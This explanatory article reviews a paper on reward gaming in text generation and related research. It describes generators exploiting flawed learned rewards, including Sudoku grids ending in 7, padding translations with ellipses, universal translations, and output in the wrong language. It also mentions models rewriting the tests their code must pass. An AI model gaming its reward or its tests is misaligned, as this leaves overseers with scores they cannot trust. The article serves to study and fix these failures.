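# Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation (Pang et al., ACL 2023)

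## How text generators are trained on learned rewards, and what the paper argues

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues at New York University and Google DeepMind posted *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* as a preprint in November 2022 and presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2023. Conditional text generation means producing a text from a given input, such as an English translation of a Chinese sentence or a summary of an article. Developers often train the program that does this, the generator, on scores from a second model, which has learned from human judgments what a good text looks like. The paper's main claim is that the generator can reach high scores while producing bad texts, even when the scoring model is very accurate on examples held back from its training.

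Pang and colleagues argue that reward gaming occurs, but leave to others the question of how easily it arises in practice. They call their work a discussion piece and use small specialised models instead of large language models.

### From annotations to a trained generator

In translation, for example, people first judge existing translations. They may rate each one as a whole, pick the better of two, or mark the words that are wrong. The conference slides by Pang and colleagues show a translation in which some private enterprises "entered the revolutionary base area". The annotators faulted "revolutionary base area" and an earlier "advantageous", so these words get a 0 and all the others a 1. Many such annotated examples make up the reward dataset.

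Next, developers train a neural network on that dataset to predict how likely each word of a new translation is to be free of error. This network is the reward model, and its output is the learned reward. The learned reward stands in for the true reward, the quality people care about, because experts can't judge translations at every step of training. The network's held-out accuracy is how often it is right on a part of the reward dataset that developers set aside to check it.

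The generator comes last. It starts as an ordinary translation model which developers have trained by maximum likelihood, meaning that it imitates reference translations. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it on a separate set of source sentences, so as to make the following quantity as large as possible on average over the texts it produces:

R(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

Here x is the input, y is the output, and R is the learned reward for the whole text. π(y | x) is the probability that the generator assigns to y, and p₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The second term penalizes the generator for moving away from the starting model. It is called the KL penalty because its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. A large β keeps the generator close to the starting model. Pang and colleagues tried values of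 β between 0.01 and 0.25 and generally kept the one that gave the highest learned reward, because they wanted to demonstrate gaming.

The paper uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that works by trial and error. The generator samples a translation according to its current probabilities, and the reward model scores it. For each word, the algorithm adds up the reward from that word to the end of the text and subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward over the last 50 updates. If the result is positive, the algorithm changes the network's parameters to make that word more likely in that position. If it is negative, the algorithm makes the word less likely. Results further from zero lead to larger changes. The calculation doesn't use a reference translation or a human reader's judgment of the sampled translation.

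Each update also changes which texts the generator tends to produce, so the reward model soon has to score texts unlike the ones it trained on. Switching to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer and widely used algorithm, would not remove this difficulty. Pang and colleagues point out that PPO guards against ending up with a low reward, which does not help when a bad text receives a high one.

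### Why a rare fault can take over

The objective above has a known exact solution, and it shows how a fault that hardly matters at the start can come to dominate. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best possible generator gives each text the probability

starting probability × exp(reward / β),

divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. Without any KL penalty, the best generator puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text.

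Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 percent of the starting model's outputs contain a bad pattern. Their true reward is 0, but the reward model scores them 0.95. The other 99 percent have both a true reward and a score of 0.50. At the optimum, the odds of the bad pattern are exp(0.45/β) times what they were in the starting model, where 0.45 is the gap between the two scores.

| Generator | Share with the bad pattern | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
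|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 48% | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 99% | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Anyone who watched only the learned reward would think training had gone very well. Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal much either, because a reward model whose only mistakes fell on that 1 percent would be right about 99 percent of the starting model's texts. Rarity does offer some protection, since if the pattern began at one output in a million, its share at β = 0.05 would still be under 1 percent. Real training also only approximates the optimum, because the generator has to produce a pattern by chance before the algorithm can reinforce it.

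In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that an unwanted behaviour becomes more common at this optimum exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among outputs that show it than among those that do not. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the same method applied to language models with rewards learned from human preferences.) When the KL penalty is strong, this comes down to comparing average rewards. When it is weak, a few extreme scores can determine the result. If only one in ten of the bad texts in the illustration scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.30, their average is 0.365, well below the 0.50 of ordinary texts. At β = 0.5 the bad pattern becomes slightly rarer, but at β = 0.05 it makes up 89 percent of outputs, so a low average score does not guarantee that training will suppress a bad pattern.

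Unwanted behavior can spread even when the reward is correct. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's hint in each question, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model went along with almost every wrong hint in the test, because following hints had gone together with reward. When the hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on the model's answers. In a separate simulation, they also confirmed that a trait cannot spread if no output shows it.

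### Three ways for a bad text to earn a high score

All this presupposes that some bad texts score well. Pang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which that can come about.

One cause of reward gaming is systematic annotation error. For example, people rating messages in a negotiation might carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective. The reward model would then learn to associate length with a high score, and the generator would produce long paragraphs whether or not they made sense. Random errors would presumably do less harm, since no feature of the text would predict them.

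Even with careful annotators, a reward dataset can contain naturally occurring spurious correlations, where some feature is linked to high scores for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, the collected translations that contain "united nations" might all happen to be good. The generator may then insert the phrase almost everywhere and surround it with gibberish. Choosing annotators who rate some varieties of a language above others can have a similar effect.

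The remaining cause is covariate shift, where the generator produces kinds of text that the reward dataset does not cover. The reward model has learned nothing about such texts, so it may score them high or low, and reinforcement learning favours those it scores high. Pang and colleagues give the example of a dialogue agent that learns to negotiate in incomprehensible sentences because its reward function does not specify the value of such sentences.

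In each case, the reward model's held-out accuracy is a poor predictor of whether the generator will fail. The held-out examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, so they have the same mislabelled paragraphs, the same phrases that happen to correlate with high scores, and the same missing kinds of text. In one of the paper's experiments, the reward model was right on 99.3 percent of the held-out examples, but the generator still failed.

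### Earlier cases

The negotiating agent comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), and it fits less neatly than the retelling suggests because its reward was not learned from annotations. The agents haggled over books, hats and balls, and the reward was the number of points the final deal was worth, so there was no reward dataset with a gap in it. The agents did drift away from human language when Lewis and colleagues updated both at once. They therefore kept one agent fixed and gave the other an imitation update after every four reinforcement-learning updates. The overwhelming majority of the new sentences their models produced were fluent English. The case does show that training on a reward that takes no account of language does nothing to keep a generator's language intelligible.

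OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known precedent, in which an agent was trained on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game's designers had written that scoring rule themselves, whereas Pang and colleagues wanted to show the same kind of failure in text generation with a reward learned from human judgments.

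### Gaming, hacking and an impossibility theorem

Reward gaming usually means that the learned reward rises while the true reward falls or stays the same. Pang and colleagues use the term slightly more broadly, for any training run in which the generator converges to high reward while producing poor text with undesirable patterns. They avoid the more common term "reward hacking" because it also covers reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the reward, for example by running code that changes it. In their experiments, the reward model stays fixed, and the generator exploits its errors.

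Other researchers use the terms more loosely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), who first defined reward hacking formally, titled their paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* as a preprint and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* in the NeurIPS proceedings. More recently, "reward hacking" has also come to mean a model cheating on a task set in a prompt, for example by rewriting the tests its code has to pass. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes this from exploiting a faulty reward during training, which is what Pang and colleagues study.

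Skalse and colleagues define hacking by comparing policies, a policy being any rule for choosing actions (here, a generator). Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, its reward and the owner's are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The pair becomes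 hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic on half of all days, earns less reward than one that cleans only the attic, but it gets more cleaning done.

Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose the set of policies contains an open region, meaning roughly that one can change all the action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is constant. This holds even among policies that already score nearly as high as possible. A finite set of policies, however, always has unhackable pairs that are neither constant nor equivalent. Pang and colleagues' summary, that non-trivial unhackable pairs do not exist in theory, is therefore too broad. A text generator can vary its word probabilities continuously,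 so it is closer to the open-region case than to the finite one, although a network of fixed size can reach only some of the conceivable policies.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". This claim is about what some pair of policies would do, and it doesn't indicate which policies training will reach. Their definition of hackability also counts harmless reversals, such as a policy with low learned reward and very good results that no training run would ever find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) finds it too restrictive, and asks for one that separates reasonable stand-ins for the true reward from unrelated ones and sets a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability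 is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that finding out when hacking occurs, and how badly, will take extensive experiments.

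## Sudoku experiments, where the right answer is known

Showing that a generator is gaming its reward requires knowing how good its outputs really are, which takes human judges for translations or summaries. Pang and colleagues therefore began with Sudoku, where a short program can check every output. A completed grid has nine rows of nine cells, each holding a digit from 1 to 9. It is valid if no digit repeats within a row, a column or one of the nine 3×3 boxes. Sudoku also let them put a chosen flaw into the reward dataset, which is difficult to do with real text.

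"Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation" turns Sudoku into text generation by writing each grid, row by row, as a string of 81 digits. The generator receives the first k digits of a valid grid and has to write the rest, with k chosen at random between 36 (the top four rows) and 80 (all but the last cell). The learned reward is the probability that the finished grid is valid, as estimated by a small classifier trained on labelled grids. An average reward of 0.85 should therefore mean that about 85 percent of the outputs are valid.

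### Five hundred wrong labels in a million

In the first experiment, the reward dataset had 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. But 500 of the grids labelled valid were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the dataset that ended in 7. This imitates annotators who consistently misjudge one kind of text, such as sentences on a rare topic. To make the classifier accurate, Pang and colleagues included 300,000 near misses among the invalid examples, each a valid grid with two cells swapped.

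The classifier was right on 99.3 percent of the held-out examples. Pang and colleagues then gave it 1,000 complete but invalid grids ending in 7, and it accepted all 1,000. It rejected another 1,000 that ended in 7 but were too short, so it was not relying on the last digit alone.

During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15 percent of the generator's outputs were valid. About 85 percent ended in 7, compared with 0.1 percent of the reference completions. A generator trained by maximum likelihood on the same 500,000 positive examples, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7 percent of the time. Maximum likelihood training did not amplify the errors because it fits the model to the frequencies in its data, where the bad pattern appears about once in a thousand examples.

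The held-out test could not have revealed the problem. About 25 of its 50,000 grids would have been invalid grids ending in 7, with the same wrong label as those in the training data, so accepting them counted as correct. Correcting those labels would hardly have helped, because the classifier already made about 350 mistakes on the test, and another 25 would have lowered its accuracy only from 99.3 to 99.25 percent.

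Pang and colleagues describe the flaw as 0.05 percent noise, which is correct for the whole dataset but makes the classifier's task sound easier than it was. Every grid ending in 7 that it saw in training had the wrong label. In an unfiltered dataset, roughly 55,000 of the 500,000 invalid grids would have ended in 7 and been labeled correctly, so 500 errors would probably have made little difference. The experiment shows what happens when annotators mislabel an entire category, even a small one.

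The size of the takeover is also a little puzzling. At the theoretical optimum described earlier, two kinds of output that score equally well keep their ratio from the starting model. The maximum-likelihood baseline would produce roughly 750 valid grids for each one ending in 7. If training started from a similar model, grids ending in 7 would have to outscore valid ones by about 0.08 at β = 0.01, or 0.42 at β = 0.05, to make up 85 percent of outputs against 15 percent for valid grids. More likely, training never came near the optimum. Writing a 7 in the last cell works for every input, but a correct completion differs from one input to the next, so a small network will probably learn the 7 first.

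### When every label is correct

In the second experiment, the reward dataset held 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 randomly sampled invalid ones, all correctly labelled. The last nine digits form the bottom row, which never contains a repeat in a valid grid. That row had a repeated digit in 99.9 percent of the invalid grids, about what chance would produce, since nine random digits all differ with probability 9!/9⁹, or 0.09 percent.

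A rule that checked only the bottom row would therefore be right on about 99.95 percent of the dataset. The classifier's held-out accuracy was 99.9 percent, which doesn't show whether it checks the whole grid or only the bottom row.

Pang and colleagues counted what the generator produced in its first 1,500 training steps:

| Last nine digits | Grid | Outputs | Share of outputs | Average learned reward |
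|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | Valid | 9,638 | 6.6% | 0.999 |
| No repeats | Invalid | 123,645 | 84.5% | 0.983 |
| Repeats | Invalid | 13,053 | 8.9% | 0.670 |

The average reward over all 146,336 outputs works out to about 0.96, although only 6.6 percent of the grids were valid. The last column shows why training did little to raise that percentage. An invalid grid without repeats in its last nine digits scored 0.313 more than one with repeats. A fully valid grid scored only 0.016 more than an invalid grid without those repeats. Since the algorithm scales its updates to differences in reward, the incentive to get the rest of the grid right was about a twentieth as strong as the incentive to avoid repeats in the last nine digits.

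The 0.670 in the bottom row of the table is odd, because these outputs should have scored close to zero if repeats almost always meant an invalid grid in the reward dataset. They probably scored higher because the generator's outputs begin with at least 36 cells of a valid grid, so they look quite unlike invalid grids sampled at random. If so, the classifier was also scoring a kind of grid it had never seen, and the experiment mixes a natural correlation with covariate shift.

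### Grids the reward dataset never covered

The third experiment examined covariate shift. The reward dataset again had 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, but every grid ended in 1. Each digit is equally likely to come last in a valid Sudoku, so the dataset left out eight-ninths of all valid grids, along with every invalid grid that ends in any other digit. Pang and colleagues made the invalid examples by swapping digits in valid grids between 1 and 20 times.

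The classifier reached 96.5 percent accuracy on held-out grids, which also all ended in 1. It accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 2 to 9. During reinforcement learning, average reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10 percent of outputs were valid.

A reward model can also become less accurate gradually, as training changes the generator. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy problem where each action is a point on a plane. The reward model accurately ranked pairs of actions from the initial policy, but its accuracy on new pairs fell quickly as training changed the policy. The true reward first improved and then got worse. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the same result on real text, with a subtitle-translation reward model that was 99.5 percent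 accurate.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Several theoretical results explain how a reward model can score well on the reward dataset and still produce a bad generator. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied reward models fitted to people's choices between outputs. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output, so only the weights must be learned. With n comparisons, the error in the learned weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when measured along the directions in which the compared outputs differ. But they also constructed a case with four possible outputs where always choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, however large n is. The data may contain little information about a rarely compared output, and a policy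 that picks the highest score will choose that output if the model overrates it enough.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a number on the possible loss. Their setting is different, since they consider methods that choose among samples from a fixed model instead of retraining it. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on that model's own outputs. Let C measure how far a better policy departs from the fixed model: it is the average, over the better policy's outputs, of how many times likelier they are under that policy. For any method of choosing, and any C from 16 up to the largest the model allows, there is a true reward and a reward model for which the method falls short of such a policy by at least

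¼ · √(C · ε²).

With a typical error of 0.1 and C = 100, the shortfall is 0.25. An error that looks small on the starting model's outputs can therefore matter a lot for outputs that model rarely produces. Both theorems describe worst cases, so they don't imply that an accurate reward model will usually fail.

The training process does not reveal the problem either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, supplies the reward. The analysis covers a check that accepts every correct output but also some wrong ones. The complete training record, with every output, reward and gradient, has the same probability distribution whether or not the accepted outputs include wrong ones, so any monitor that reads only this record will raise the alarm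 equally often in both cases. Pang and colleagues could see the failure in the Sudoku experiments only because they had a separate way of checking validity.

Experiments on larger models have since suggested that the kind of error matters more than the rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used a design much like the Sudoku one. They planted errors in an automatic checker for arithmetic problems and used it to train language models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly just slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write useless code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

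In another test, a checker with fewer errors produced worse models. One version accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side, and the models' accuracy stopped improving too early. Another version accepted them on only one side, so it made strictly fewer errors, but the models trained with it ended up worse, presumably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

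Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar conclusion from a survey of 58 studies. They argue that the outcome depends mainly on whether the model can learn to trigger an error. In one experiment they review, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72 percent on a mathematics test when trained with reversed rewards for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 76 percent without errors. But models tolerate random errors only up to a point, and a different model of similar size collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed.

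Held-out accuracy can still help developers discard poor reward models, even if it can't show which of the better ones are safe to optimise. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compared reward models' scores with the results of using them to train language models. Low-scoring reward models tended to give worse results, but among those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, a higher score made little difference.

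### Limits of the synthetic design

The Sudoku experiments leave no doubt about the size of the failure, but they are less conclusive about its causes, because Pang and colleagues report no control run that removed only the flaw. This hardly matters for the first experiment, since only the 500 wrong labels would lead 85 percent of outputs to end in 7. For the third experiment, they don't report how many invalid outputs ended in 2 to 9. The classifier's near-perfect record on invalid grids ending in 1 suggests that most did, but the generator might also have found invalid grids ending in 1 that the classifier accepted.

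Choosing β, the weight of the KL penalty, for the highest learned reward also favoured gaming. For Sudoku, Pang and colleagues tried only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and they show no runs with a stronger penalty, which might have kept the final 7s rare. They repeated the first experiment with a different baseline in the algorithm and got similar results.

The Sudoku generators had 43,000 parameters, tiny even by 2022 standards. A larger network might complete more grids correctly and have less to gain from a shortcut, or it might be better at finding shortcuts. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), whom Pang and colleagues cite, found that more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more in traffic control and other simulated tasks. The collapse that Egashira and colleagues observed at 7 billion parameters also suggests that size alone does not prevent reward gaming, although their reward came from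 a hand-written checker, not a learned model.

It is less clear how often a rare flaw takes over. Egashira and colleagues also ran the arithmetic experiment with many different three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases that tended to go with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common, but rarer ones faded during training and did no harm, even though the checker accepted every answer that contained one. All the phrases they tried appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the model's initial outputs. In the Sudoku experiment, a final 7 was probably far rarer at the start and was always wrong, yet it spread to most of the outputs. The rarer phrases may have faded because the arithmetic models were quickly learning to solve the problems, so behaviour that went with wrong answers was already becoming less common.

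There is some theory behind the idea that rare flaws are harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that reward errors make little difference if they affect only outputs that are improbable enough at the start. They assumed a much simpler model than a neural network, with a single input and exact gradients. Their limit on the initial probability is

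2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where ε is the change in the trained model that one is willing to accept, Δ is the largest error in the reward, B is the size of the largest feature vector and T is the training time. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = B = 1, the faulty outputs must start below about one in 110,000 for the guarantee to hold until T = 1, and below one in 2.4 billion for it to hold until T = 2. The guarantee therefore weakens very quickly as training continues, and it offers little reassurance about a long run like those in the Sudoku experiments.

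## Translation and summarisation experiments

The Sudoku experiments used tiny networks, and in two of the three cases Pang and colleagues deliberately put a flaw into the reward dataset. They also trained generators for three real tasks, using existing human annotations. They added no flaws to these datasets, so any undesirable pattern had to come from ordinary annotation and training.

### Chinese-English translation with a reward for each word

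The first task was Chinese-to-English translation, with the word-by-word reward described earlier. The annotations follow the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, which Freitag, Foster and colleagues applied to the output of leading translation systems in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Professional translators read each segment in the context of its document, highlighted the errors and graded their severity. They marked at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there were more.

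The reward model is a classifier that scores each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), and a translation's reward is the sum of its token scores. One sentence in the paper's experimental details describes a token's score as the probability of an error, but this must be a mistake, because error-free words get the high score according to the main text and the conference slides.

The translator had 82.6 million parameters, about 1,900 times as many as the Sudoku generators. During reinforcement learning, the total reward rose, and the share of sampled translations containing an ellipsis ("...") climbed to over three quarters. The classifier gave these ellipses scores close to 1. BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human reference, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and did not exceed 21.0 in any run.

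Pang and colleagues attribute the translator's overuse of ellipses to the reward dataset, in which annotators had left 98.3 percent of ellipses unmarked. When they retrained the reward model and the translator, other repeated phrases appeared. One translator overused the word "conduct". Where the reference had countries reporting evidence of Zika transmission, the model wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". "Conduct" makes up only 0.01 percent of the tokens in the dataset, and about 95 percent of its occurrences are error-free. In another run, the translator overused "in accordance with".

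These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper does not give the share of error-free tokens in the whole dataset, which is probably high. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (2024) reports an average of one marked error per sentence in a sample of 1,000 MQM examples. If 95 percent of all tokens were error-free, "conduct" would be no more likely than the average token to be error-free, and the classifier would have no correlation to learn. The error-free share for ellipses is more likely to be above average, because translators who could mark only five errors would presumably leave out a stray punctuation mark first, and Freitag and colleagues gave minor punctuation errors a tenth of the weight of other minor errors.

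Covariate shift could explain the "conduct" result without any such correlation. The annotators mostly saw the word in output from a competent system, which usually used it correctly. They would have seen few misuses such as countries "conducting evidence", and a classifier that has learned to accept "conduct" in normal sentences may accept it anywhere.

The reward, as the paper defines it, also favours extra words, because every token the classifier accepts adds a score of up to 1. These runs used β = 0.1. At the theoretical optimum described earlier, adding a token with a score near 1 would multiply a translation's odds against the shorter version by about 20,000 relative to the starting model, if the other scores stayed the same. An ellipsis is an easy token to add, and "have been able to conduct" is three words longer than "have reported". Pang and colleagues don't report whether the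 translations became longer, which would be a simple test of this explanation.

Pang et al. point out that their KL penalty coefficient, β, is a hundred times the value in a 2022 Anthropic paper on training an assistant. But the penalty's effective strength depends on the size of the rewards, and here a 30-token sentence could earn a reward of almost 30.

### Summaries of two words

AgreeSum is a summarisation task in which the summary of a cluster of articles has to be faithful to every one of them. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgments of whether a summary was faithful to an article, then used it as the reward for a 406-million-parameter summariser. More than 90 percent of the resulting summaries were at most two tokens long.

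Pang and colleagues present this failure as covariate shift, because the shortest summary in the reward dataset had seven tokens and the classifier was not trained on any shorter ones. The classifier's held-out accuracy was 79 percent, so the example does not show a very accurate reward model failing.

The classifier may have been right to rate the one- or two-word summaries as faithful. Summaries that short make almost no claims that an article could contradict, and Pang and colleagues accept that a near-empty summary can technically count as faithful. In that case, the problem is that the reward left out informativeness, which a good summary also needs.

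The two explanations need different fixes. If the classifier overrates short summaries because its training data contained none, developers can annotate some and retrain it. If the objective is incomplete, careful annotators would label many of those summaries faithful, and training on these labels would make the classifier rate them even higher. Developers would instead have to ask the annotators a different question or add a separate reward for content.

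Pang and colleagues could have told these cases apart by asking people whether the two-word summaries were faithful, but they report no such check. An incomplete objective seems the better explanation. It would make AgreeSum more like the negotiating agents, whose reward did not depend on language, than like the Sudoku grids with unfamiliar endings.

### German-English translation with BLEURT

BLEURT is a learned metric that predicts how people would rate a translation by comparing it with a human reference. Pang and colleagues used a version with about 30 million parameters as the reward for a German-English translator. The average score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of inputs over 180 tokens became increasingly repetitive.

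They measured repetition as the percentage of three-token sequences that had already appeared in the text. The paper illustrates this with the string

a b c e d c e d c d.

The string "abcedcedcd" contains eight three-letter sequences: abc, bce, ced, edc, dce, ced, edc and dcd. The second "ced" and the second "edc" are repeats. The paper counts only the last five sequences, so 2/5, or 40 percent, are repeats. Counting all eight would give 25 percent. Leaving out three sequences makes almost no difference in a text of 180 tokens.

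Reference translations of the long inputs had an average repetition of 12 percent. One of the model's outputs had almost 40 percent; it starts as a list of fictional foster children and ends with "you know" over and over. Repetition remained a problem even at the larger values of β.

Pang and colleagues again point to missing data. Of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's reward dataset, only 58 had more than 40 percent repetition, and about one in 10,000 was longer than 180 tokens. On the long inputs during the first 45,000 training steps, outputs with more than 40 percent repetition scored an average of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20 percent.

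BLEURT therefore rewarded repetition very slightly instead of penalising it. If training used the metric's usual scale from 0 to 1, the difference in reward was 0.004. At β = 0.05, the value that gave the highest validation score, this would increase the odds of a repetitive output by only about 8 percent at the optimum.

Even this small advantage may be an artefact. Scores and repetition both rose during training, so the repetitive outputs probably came mostly from later steps, when scores were higher anyway. Among outputs from the same stage of training, the repetitive ones might have scored lower.

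The reward for repetition probably did not cause the increase. Long inputs were rare, so updates that improved ordinary translations may also have damaged long ones. Pang and colleagues mention that models trained by maximum likelihood often assign high probability to repetitive text. A reward that does not depend on repetition would not correct either problem. This still fits their broad definition of reward gaming, but it differs from a generator learning that a bad pattern raises its reward.

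### Translations that suit any reference

The same metric failed much more clearly in experiments that Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They started with ordinary translation models for six language directions and trained each further on one metric at a time. The model generated 12 translations of each source sentence, and training shifted probability towards those with higher scores. This method, minimum risk training, differs from REINFORCE in its details but also rewards any output that scores well on the metric.

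After training on BLEURT, the English-German model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences into the same German sentence, which praises a hotel's location and staff. Another 386 outputs differed from it only by a capital letter. BLEURT scored this sentence 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.90 when the reference was the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues call it a universal translation because it gets a high score regardless of the reference.

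Pang et al. attribute the choice of subject to the translation model's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. The model could already produce such sentences easily, so training could reinforce them often.

The results depended on the direction of translation. The table compares each model at its highest BLEURT score with the same model before this training. COMET, another learned metric, can become negative, so it can fall by more than 100 percent.

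| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | 1,400 |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | 250 |

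Translation into English stayed stable with BLEURT, while the German and Chinese outputs collapsed. Pang and colleagues used BLEURT for German-to-English translation, where Yan and colleagues found little damage on average. This suggests that the repetition in long texts was a local problem in an otherwise working translator. However, the two groups used different versions of BLEURT, and the English outputs in the table come from much shorter training.

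Translating into English does not always prevent reward gaming. Yan and colleagues also trained models on BARTScore, which scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it. After this training, the German-English model's most frequent output was a long string of "Mallorca!", and the Chinese-English model also collapsed.

Pang et al. prevented the English-German collapse by mixing in ordinary imitation training, or by combining BLEURT with a second metric. When they added BERTScore or COMET, almost all the test outputs were different from one another again. But they identified failures by a fall in the other metrics, so they would miss a weakness that all the metrics share.

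### Copied text and the wrong language

Larger models and newer metrics have not solved the problem. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (March 2026) trained LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to translate between about 100 languages. Many of these languages have few reference translations, so they used MetricX-24, a leading metric that can score a translation using only the source text. Scores range from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

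For one English sentence to be translated into Chinese, the metric gave −0.66 to an English paraphrase, −3.59 to a Japanese translation, and −3.70 to a Chinese translation that added false details. When Liu and colleagues used the metric as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67 to 92.43 percent.

Part of this failure resembles the AgreeSum case. The metric received only the source and the output, not the language the user had asked for. Without that information, a good Portuguese translation might deserve a high score even if the user wanted Spanish, but a high score for an English paraphrase of an English sentence is harder to justify.

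A model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to exploit the metric in a different way, by writing its translation twice. MetricX can also compare a translation with a reference, which follows the translation in its input, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference. All of the small model's outputs repeated the translation, while the larger models never learned to do this.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two checks, in a method they call WALAR. The first identifies the language of the output and gives −25 if it is wrong. The second uses another network to match words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. It produces a score from 0 to 1, which falls if the translation leaves things out or adds things. For an output in the right language, the full reward is

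MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score.

The following table shows the effect of adding the checks one at a time. The scores for BLEU and xCOMET, another learned metric, are averages for translation from seven languages. xCOMET takes its minimum value when the output is in the wrong language. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length | BLEU | xCOMET |
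|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83 tokens | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 tokens | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| With language check | 3.96% | 79 tokens | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| With both checks | 4.44% | 65 tokens | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check alone removed most of the wrong-language outputs, but the translations were still too long and BLEU was below its original level. Adding the word check corrected both problems, yet xCOMET scores were slightly higher without it. Developers who relied on a second learned metric to catch the faults of the first would probably have chosen the worse model.

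Other tests support the repair. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, gave the original model an average rating of 57.25 out of 100 and the model trained with both checks 67.03. Human raters also compared the two models on two language pairs. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the new model's translation in 42 percent of cases and found the two equally good in 34 percent. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51 and 39 percent.

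Words copied from the source match it perfectly, so the word check could reward a translation that mixed the two languages, and the language identifier often missed such mixtures. Liu and colleagues therefore added a tool that finds and masks the foreign passages before scoring. BLEU improved as they raised the weight on the word check to 20, but fell at 25.

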